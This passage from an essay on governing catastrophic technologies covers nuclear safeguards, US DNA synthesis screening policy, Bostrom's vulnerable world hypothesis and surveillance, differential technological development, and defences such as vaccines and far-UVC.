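The existing system is more modest. States keep their own nuclear industries and declare how much nuclear material they hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the declarations. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras, and compare what they find with what the state declared. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb.

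Even plutonium is hard to measure accurately in large quantities. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely on cameras and seals as well as the accounts.

Secret sites are a bigger problem. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

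Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Safeguards are part of the reason, along with alliances and the difficulty of making fissile material. Safeguards make a secret programme slower, more expensive and easier to notice. That is enough to limit the number of nuclear states, but not to protect against a weapon that could end the world if one programme succeeded.

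### DNA synthesis screening

Biology has no material that regulators can control the way they control plutonium. The closest equivalent is the companies that make DNA to order, because many laboratories buy their DNA online. Banning synthetic DNA would make little sense. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes synthetic DNA and related molecules as fundamental to American biotechnology, but also open to misuse.

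Jason Gammack, an executive in the DNA synthesis industry, says that when an order matches a known pathogen or toxin, a careful company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks Congress to make this compulsory. Many companies have agreed to a common screening procedure, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that don't.

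A single careless supplier can also undo much of the protection that the others provide. If 95% of suppliers screened every order perfectly, an attacker who knew which ones did not could buy from them. Screening would still stop people who act on impulse or do not know which suppliers fail to screen, but the share of orders screened greatly overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

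Until recently, American rules on screening were voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that makes screening a condition for federally funded research. According to the Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), researchers with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

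The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded researchers or anyone outside the United States. It applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length), and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could spread many shorter orders among several suppliers. NIST has to make the system work, but the government hasn't given it enough extra money to do so. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Gronvall and Esvelt both still support screening, 王 reports.

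Only legislation can extend the duty to everyone in the country. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all providers of synthetic genes to screen orders and customers. California has been considering a similar law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, responded to the November policy with *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which urges Congress to close the gap with existing legislative text.

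American rules may have some influence abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, without any treaty. This is quicker than negotiating a global regulator and could bring in most large suppliers, but not companies with no American customers.

Telling forbidden from permitted sequences is becoming harder too. Most screening checks whether a sequence resembles known dangers, but artificial intelligence can help people design one that looks unfamiliar and does the same harm. A federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 so that companies would also look for dangerous functions. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. Predicting what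 an unfamiliar sequence will do is a research problem, and companies would have to solve it for every order.

| What a regulator needs | Nuclear safeguards | American DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Control of access | Scarce material that few countries can make | Approved suppliers and new machines, though other sources remain |
| A way to tell forbidden from permitted work | Quantities and purity of declared material | Comparison with known dangers, and checks on customers |
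| Inspection | International inspectors, cameras and seals | Suppliers check orders, and NIST oversees the system |
| Penalties | Sanctions, if powerful states agree | Mainly exclusion from sales to federally funded researchers |

Hughes's essay mentions a stricter proposal, made by the biologist George Church in 2005, to fit DNA synthesizers with electronic locators, program them not to make dangerous sequences, and register them with an international authority. Twenty-one years later, the American policy adopts a small part of this proposal, and every machine sold in the meantime has made the rest harder to carry out.

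### Too early to know, too late to act

Church's proposal came early, when fewer laboratories had such machines and fewer people saw a need for rules. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change.

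*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds that it is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already know what a new industry's waste will do in a river, even though nobody can predict how the industry will develop. Most successes in environmental regulation have involved familiar harms like this.

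Nuclear power and aviation succeeded for a different reason. Their accidents are hard to predict because they are rare and have complicated causes, but the risks come from a limited number of facilities or standard designs operated by competent organisations. Engineers can add several layers of backup and learn from small failures. Chernobyl killed about 35 people at the time and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

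This record is reassuring about ordinary risks but much less so about existential ones. Governments allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later, which worked because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, but nobody would be left to study a disaster that killed everyone.

Engineered diseases do not fit Collingridge's pattern very well, because scientists already understand how contagion does harm. Work on them is hard to control because it needs only small laboratories, and there are a great many of those. *Social Control of Technological Risks* predicts more trouble from risks with newly discovered causes, from technologies whose effects depend on how people react to them, and from vague, general-purpose capabilities that spread widely.

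The article also describes a political problem that better science might not solve. Studies of fisheries found that when nobody was sure how many fish a fleet could safely catch, political pressure favoured optimistic estimates, so boats caught too many. A regulator of dangerous biology would face similar pressure from companies, universities and ministers who want the benefits.

### Who has to prove what?

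Little is known about a technology early on, so regulators have to decide what to do without full knowledge. The precautionary principle favours protection in such cases. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it.

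Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. It also requires regulators to count the benefits a restriction would prevent, which they have a strong incentive to ignore.

More's principle usefully corrects the strong version of precaution, which gives no answer when both choices are dangerous. Nobody can prove that it is perfectly safe to research a new vaccine or to face the next pandemic without it. But his burden of proof is wrong for irreversible disasters, because the disaster itself might be the first proof of harm. It makes more sense for the burden to depend on the worst plausible outcome. Critics of a new telephone should have to show that it does harm, while anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria should have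 to show that the bacteria cannot spread.

Even careful proof can fail. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield six megatonnes, or at most eight. It yielded fifteen, because a form of lithium they had expected to be inert took part in the reaction. In 1942, some of the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Hughes recounts that Arthur Compton, one of their leaders, thought they should accept a risk of at most three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. The calculations ruled out the danger and, luckily, were correct.

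### What if there is nothing to control?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers technologies that ordinary regulation could not control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks they have avoided a black one mainly through luck.

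His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not remove those materials from the world, or keep such a simple method secret for long. Scientists whose laboratories it closed would wonder why, and some would work out the answer. A few people would want to destroy a city, even if almost everyone else did not.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue their own interests, and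 a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. Either would fall far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention threatens the whole species.

He describes four types of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

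| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain by each doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance with ordinary enforcement |
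| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment |

Type 1 is the hardest for a regulator, because deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying, and education or psychiatry would have to reach almost all of them. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The number might be one, or it might be thousands. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of k powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the chance of disaster by

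log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.30 / k.

That is 10 percentage points for a range of three powers of ten, and 5 for a range of six.

Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could deal with the whole range of Type 1 dangers. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and officers intervene if they see signs of an attack. At about $140 per person a year, watching eight billion people would cost $1.1 trillion annually. If a single attacker could kill billions, every country would need such a system, so a global authority would have to compel any that refused.

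Bostrom says that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, and that it gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other considerations might outweigh that reason. Many of his critics miss that he does not claim the hypothesis is true or that the Panopticon would be a good idea overall.

### How accurate would the policing have to be?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out a destructive attack if it were easy. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. He suggests that, after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would be 800,000 innocent people, so the software used to identify plotters could wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000. An error rate of one in a thousand would put 8 million innocent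 people in prison.

It would also have to stop almost everyone who tried to attack. If each of the 8,000 tried, and a single success meant catastrophe, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still let about eight through. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than one in about 76,000. Such accuracy would be extraordinary even without corrupt or lazy officers, and nobody could fully test the system in advance. The task is easier if civilisation could survive a few attacks, or if an attack takes months of visible preparation.

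Timing adds to the difficulty. Bostrom points out that a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Governments would then have to accept most of the political danger of surveillance without knowing whether the technological threat was real.

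### The risk of permanent tyranny

A world government that could stop any crime could also stop any opposition. Bostrom acknowledges that such a government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, there might never be another chance at political progress. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition.

A world tyranny may last longer than earlier tyrannies did. Foreign armies overthrew Nazi Germany, and many people in communist Eastern Europe could see that their western neighbours lived better. A world state would have no foreign enemies and no neighbours to compare it with, and complete surveillance would make it very hard to organise a revolt.

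A rough calculation shows how small the risk of tyranny would have to be. Suppose that global surveillance removed 80% of the danger from engineered pathogens, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. On Ord's estimate of that danger, surveillance would be worth having on these grounds alone if it had less than a 2.7% chance of producing permanent tyranny over the next century. On the superforecasters' estimate, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 12,000. It is hard to believe that anyone could build the Panopticon with a risk that low. Even 2.7% seems optimistic, given how often rulers with much weaker powers have abused them.

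Critics also doubt that governments would use such powers well, even if they never became tyrannical. States already fail to solve many domestic problems. For example, they subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the beneficiaries are organised and the victims are not. Greater power would not change those incentives. The rulers of a world state might also suppress useful inventions that threatened their position, and develop dangerous weapons to protect it.

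This is a strong objection to trusting a world government with technology in general. It is a weaker objection to trusting one only to stop mass murder, since the rulers and their families would usually be among the victims. But nobody knows how to create an agency with complete knowledge of everyone's activities and confine it to one task.

Bostrom proposes designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but governments have often kept emergency powers and added to them in the next emergency.

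### Can surveillance protect freedom?

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He uses "provably" to mean strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible, not a proof that the whole system is good.

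He is encouraged that companies such as Apple seem to have done little harm with information that the East German secret police could never have collected. He also notes that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no competition, so obvious improvements remain untried. The comparison with Apple is weaker than he suggests. As he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him. Courts and competitors also restrain it, and customers can leave. A system that could stop every attack would need officers who can arrest people, and nobody could opt out of it.

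His idea looks more promising for narrow purposes. DNA companies could, in principle, check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning anything else about the customer's research. This would protect privacy and trade secrets, two of the main concerns raised against inspection since Joy's essay, but it would not catch someone who never places an order.

Hughes thought openness protects people. In his view, the worst threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed societies. In open societies, trade unions, journalists and campaigners can notice a pattern of illness and raise the alarm. The Soviet Union's long concealment of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk supports his view. Some people extend the argument to weapons. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how hydrogen bombs work, and its author argued that secrecy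 helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny.

Openness about institutions doesn't require openness about methods. The public can know which laboratories handle dangerous viruses, who funds them and what accidents they have had, without knowing how to make the viruses. Hughes recognised this, since he also wanted reviewers to censor some papers. But openness of any kind gives little protection against someone working alone, whose neighbours may see nothing unusual.

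### If there are no black balls

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without new policing or global government. He used to assume this but now has doubts. He points out that people would have found an atomic bomb absurd before they understood the physics. As late as 1945, Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons expert, said that the bomb would never go off.

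Nobody can test these hypotheses in the usual way, because they concern every technology people might ever invent. A disaster would show that at least one terrible invention was possible, but no number of safe inventions would show that the next one is safe. Whether the world is vulnerable also depends on more than physics. As Nielsen notes, a virus's ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity, so better vaccines could make a vulnerable world friendlier.

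If the world is friendly, the Panopticon would bring the dangers of tyranny without protecting people any better than ordinary regulation could. Screening DNA orders, checking staff at high-risk laboratories and tracking disease outbreaks would still be worthwhile, because ordinary pandemics do enough harm to justify them. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, for example by having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

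Nuclear safeguards would still be necessary. States already have weapons that could kill billions of people, so the case for inspecting governments holds even if no future invention lets individuals do the same.

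## Can risk be cut by changing the order in which technologies arrive?

The regulators Hughes wanted would have to find the people doing dangerous work, whereas a good vaccine protects people from an engineered virus even if nobody finds its maker. Differential technological development puts such defences first. If they arrive in time, this approach seems well suited to the dangers regulators handle worst, such as small laboratories that are easy to hide.

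### From Bostrom's principle to a policy for funders

The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds it among the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states and taught cities how to withstand sieges so that attacking would become impractical.

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002, in the same paper that defined existential risk. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage and comments on it paragraph by paragraph. Bostrom thought an imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild. Because bans had this weakness, he wanted policy to focus on the speed and order in which technologies develop. In biology, this meant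 promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

He restated the idea as a general principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, then adapted it for people who fund and regulate research. They argued that efforts to make innovation responsible had mostly dealt with one technology at a time and neglected how technologies affect each other's risks. They first proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, but in the revised abstract they more modestly offer only "one lens" for finding options, which governments should then weigh against other concerns. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also renames the approach.

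### Why a delay asks less than a ban

If Bostrom's completion conjecture is right, a permanent ban on a dangerous technology would have to last as long as scientific research continues, whereas a delay only has to last until the defence is ready. A ban that collapsed after ten years would fail if it was meant to be permanent, but it would succeed fully if its purpose was to allow ten years to finish a vaccine.

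Sandberg's survey of past bans gives some support to this lower aim. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. A treaty against blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and there has been little interest in them since. The American government had much less success in the 1990s when it tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, because computer code is so easy to copy. Sandberg found no completely effective ban, but he found that bans hold back research and commerce more than they hold back the technologies themselves, since researchers usually work openly and businesses avoid legal trouble. Bans therefore seem more useful for delaying a technology than for stopping it permanently.

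People must also be able to change the order of inventions. Some inventions depend on others, as the telegraph depended on electricity, but many develop slowly and independently. Semaphore systems were possible long before anyone made the effort to build them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, since people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

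Speeding up a defence requires even less agreement than delaying a danger, because the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing. Suppose that ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognising the value of a protective technology. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The true figure would be lower, because funders read the same reports and follow the same fashions, and because one grant may not be enough. A single funder is also equally free to pay for something that only looks protective. Researchers have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which might prevent human epidemics but would also create an obvious biosecurity risk.

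Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition has delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a legal ban. He is right that bans overlap with Bostrom's proposal, half of which is to delay dangerous technologies. Delay is also the harder half, and in a passage quoted in the online post *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that it may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, leads the field.

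### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues divide protective technologies into three classes, which they define in a summary called *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*.

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using the weapon without a code.
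- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source. A vaccine protects people from a virus but leaves the virus as it was.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal-fired power stations.

The boundaries between defensive, safety and substitute technologies are loose. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although manufacturers build them into the car. It is more useful to distinguish the classes by whose cooperation they need. A safety technology works only if the owner of the dangerous thing installs it and uses it properly. The American military, for example, resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A substitute attracts people who want the benefit, but it has no appeal for someone who wants to do harm. Only defensive technologies are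 likely to help much against a cult trying to cause a plague.

Sandbrink and colleagues recommend starting with a specific risk. A government or funder looks across all technologies for ones that would reduce that risk, and asks whether it can predict their effects and change their timing. It then weighs the options more broadly. Governments can act through research budgets and regulation, charities through grants, and companies through their social responsibility policies.

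A health ministry worried about engineered influenza, for example, might list broad vaccines, better masks, cleaner indoor air and the screening of DNA orders as defences. It would fund whichever of these were held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of ideas, and delay experiments that make the virus more contagious. Sandberg expects money to achieve most in neglected, unglamorous fields that already have a working technology to improve. Early research in a field usually teaches a lot, while later advances take more and more work.

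Solar power is the best evidence that deliberate support can speed up a substitute. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by at least a decade, but each had a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and a rival to beat. Solar panels had steadier, less dramatic support. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Early purchases therefore lowered the price for later buyers.

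Substitutes bring risks of their own. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies 12 trade-offs between one risk and another for solar energy and another 12 for electric vehicles. Refrigerators are a more worrying precedent, because a global danger replaced a local one. Manufacturers switched from ammonia, which is poisonous, to chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer to have in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer and had to be replaced in turn.

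### A worked example of the gap

The following figures are invented to show how timing affects risk. Suppose that a dangerous technology brings a 2% chance of catastrophe every year until people have a defence. If the gap between the danger and the defence lasts g years, the total risk is

P = 1 − 0.98^g.

A ten-year gap gives a risk of about 18%. If funders bring the defence forward by five years, the risk falls to about 10%. Closing the gap removes this risk altogether, without a permanent ban.

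Delaying the danger by five years would have the same effect as bringing the defence forward by five, as long as the delay didn't also slow the defence. A funder can therefore try whichever is feasible, or do some of each.

Few defences are perfect, however. The second column of results below assumes that the defence removes only 90% of the yearly risk, leaving 0.2%.

| Gap before the defence | Total risk over 50 years, perfect defence | Total risk over 50 years, defence that removes 90% |
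|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 25% |
| 5 years | 10% | 17% |
| None | 0% | 10% |
| Defence never arrives | 64% | 64% |

Even with no gap, the imperfect defence leaves about a 10% risk over fifty years, and the risk keeps growing after that. Improving that defence matters as much as getting it sooner. The gap ends only when people use the defence, which may be years after someone invents it.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

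Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned a version of this strategy into a political programme he called "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and differential development. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits him with setting out the programme first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he answered people who wanted all technology to advance as quickly as possible. He agreed that technology had done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed.

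Buterin included physical defences against weapons and microbes, and defences for information, such as secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He preferred defences that don't need a powerful authority to run them. One of his examples was Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer and so help its people govern themselves.

This preference separates him from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously because they reduce risk. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, since so many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Both views are compatible with differential development, so the principle alone doesn't settle whether to develop surveillance, which is one of the most important choices. Given the danger of permanent tyranny, Buterin's restriction seems wise for any defence that works without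 central control, such as an air filter, but a system for finding plotters needs that control.

In his 2025 update, Buterin accepted that developing defensive technologies faster might not be enough if very powerful artificial intelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm. If liability proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to temporarily cut the world's available computing power. These proposals go well beyond accelerating defence, and they depend on the kind of international agreement that d/acc was partly meant to avoid.

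Another difficulty, which *Thinking Out Loud* points out, is that a protective technology can move risk onto other people, as a large car protects its driver but endangers people in smaller ones. A country with excellent defences might also take greater risks with a technology, because it would suffer less if something went wrong. Cheap defences that anyone can copy reduce this problem, which is another argument for Buterin's preference.

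### Could markets supply safety?

Nielsen asks how to get a free society, and particularly its markets, to prioritize protective technologies. He observes that markets already do this well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never fully recovered its reputation after three of them crashed within about a year, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. He calls this process a "safety loop".

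The loop depends on how customers perceive danger. According to *Consumers' risk perception, market demand, and firm innovation*, people who perceive more risk will pay more for safety, which can encourage companies to develop safer products. But companies may also become less willing to develop anything new that seems risky, and heavy news coverage of rare accidents can distort what customers fear.

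The loop fails almost completely for existential risk. The harm falls mainly on people who bought nothing, it may come decades later, and an extinction would leave no customers to switch suppliers. Protection is also a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they paid. Suppose a $10 billion programme would save a hundred countries $1 billion each. The world would gain ten times what it spent, but a country that paid for the programme alone would lose $9 billion. If one large country stood to save $25 billion, it would have a good reason to pay for the whole programme, and the others would benefit for free. Protection is therefore likely to be underfunded but not completely neglected.

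Among other remedies, Nielsen suggests taxing companies by the amount of harm they impose on others. This works for pollution that inspectors can measure, but the right rate would be very hard to set for an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a project might kill ten million people and the government values each life at $10 million. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the tax should be $100 million, but at one in a billion it should be $100,000. The estimates for engineered pathogens described earlier differ by a factor of 330, so the company and its critics could both cite serious people to support very different taxes.

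He also mentions dominant assurance contracts, in which people pledge money towards a shared project that goes ahead only if the pledges reach a target. If they don't, everyone who pledged gets their money back with a bonus, so nobody loses money by pledging when too few others do. This might pay for air filters in an office building. It is much less likely to pay for a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist, since most of the people it would protect have never heard of the project and many are not yet born. Nielsen notes that societies have dealt with many past risks through a mix of government and voluntary action instead of the market.

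### Can anyone tell which technologies protect people?

When Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors made the opposite mistake in the 1960s. They saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

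Even after people understand a technology, they may disagree about whether it is protective. A shield against nuclear missiles could let a country strike first with less fear of retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. A force able to retaliate after an attack may prevent a war, although it can also destroy cities. Vaccines seem much safer to classify as protective, and Nielsen thinks they usually are, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. A passage quoted by Wen (2024), in *differential technology development*, makes the related point that it matters who develops a technology and in what context, as well as when.

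Opinions about which technologies should arrive first also change as people's fears change. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence (artificial intelligence far beyond human ability) to arrive early, partly because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence differential development, although he finds it plausible that such work will prove essential.

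Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable but not hopeless. He thinks it is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when improvements are gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. People could tell before building an atomic bomb that it would be far more destructive than dynamite, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, an experiment designed to make a virus more contagious is plainly dangerous, whatever else researchers learn from it.

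This answer is good enough to guide part of a research budget. Funders can begin with things that act directly on a known danger, such as masks, without having to classify every invention. They should avoid general-purpose technologies whose effects depend on a long chain of other events. Nielsen sensibly recommends that independent assessors with varied views review the choices regularly. But the greatest danger may come from technologies that don't exist yet, and a funder cannot commission a specific defence against those. Broad defences help a little, since an air filter can catch a virus that nobody has identified.

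### When defensive research speeds up the danger

Defensive research sometimes helps attackers, though Joy's claim that shields would be as dangerous as the threats was too general. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine against future strains may create some of those strains, and others could use the methods it develops and the people it trains. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described "technology couplings", in which developing one technology predictably leads to another, so funders who speed up the first also bring the second closer.

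In the worked example, a defensive programme lowers the risk only if it brings the defence forward by more years than the danger. If it brings the defence forward by five years and the danger by three, the gap shrinks from ten years to eight, and the risk falls from 18% to 15%. It would have fallen to 10% if the danger's date had not changed. If the programme instead brings the danger forward by seven years, the gap grows to twelve and the risk rises to about 22%. Nielsen says that he and many others have argued that some safety research on artificial intelligence probably sped up the technology itself.

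Delaying a dangerous technology can also delay the defence against it. If researchers cannot develop the defence until they have the technology to study, both arrive later by the same amount. This may postpone a catastrophe, but the period between the technology's arrival and the defence's is as long as before.

Funders can reduce the first problem by choosing defences that would teach attackers little. Researchers can improve masks, air cleaning and sewage tests for new diseases without making a more dangerous virus. Sandberg proposes developing vaccines against a whole class of pathogens, with proper containment. That is better than preparing for one invented strain at a time, though it still requires some work with dangerous organisms. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the more ambitious possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. This would be ideal, but it is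 hard to see how to design a biological method that way.

### Threats without a defence

Some dangers have no adequate defence in sight. Nobody has a shield that could stop thousands of nuclear warheads at once, and if someone built one, attackers could respond with more missiles. No defence would help against a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. If mirror bacteria spread through the wild, doctors might find drugs for infected people, but treating every forest would be almost impossible.

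In these cases there is no defence to speed up, so delaying the dangerous technology until one exists amounts to banning it. Substitutes may still reduce demand for the technology. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so better chemistry might provide the drugs without the organism. Stores of food would help survivors of many disasters, and Nielsen adds self-sufficient space colonies, which would be out of reach of some dangers on Earth but are a very long way off.

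Sandberg also says the approach fails when people see the situation as a zero-sum contest. Almost nobody objects to funding vaccines first, and scientists usually welcome new money. But a general who wants a weapon the enemy cannot stop does not want the defence to arrive first.

### What defensive programmes have achieved

Cryptographers have come closest to building a defence before the threat arrives. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote, so researchers began developing replacements that it could not break. NIST published its first three finished standards for these replacements in August 2024, before anyone was known to have built a computer that powerful. The protection is still incomplete, because organisations have to install the new systems, and a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the computer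 exists.

Biology is a harder test of this approach. Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* discusses three kinds of defence: vaccines that work against many pathogens, advanced protective equipment, and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air.

Earlier investment in vaccine research helped scientists develop covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Scientists had spent decades working on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, and had already studied related coronaviruses. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines in December. The fastest previous vaccine development, for mumps, took about four years. One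 modelling team estimated that covid vaccines of all kinds prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

COVID-19 had killed at least 3 million people by the end of 2020, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. Designing the vaccine took days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it took months or years. A faster-spreading or deadlier virus could do most of its damage in that time. More research on vaccine design would not have shortened the wait much, so funding might do more good if it went to factories and to trials that can start immediately.

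Air disinfection could work from the first day of an outbreak, because it doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to groups of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed ward air when ultraviolet lamps were on. Trials in schools have had less consistent results. Lamps in some Philadelphia classrooms greatly reduced measles in 1941, but later trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and at home.

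Those lamps had to shine above people's heads, because ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can burn the eyes and skin. Far-UVC appears to be safer, so it could disinfect the air people are breathing. It reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98% in a room-sized test chamber, but there is much less evidence that it prevents infections in ordinary buildings. The lamps also produce some ozone.

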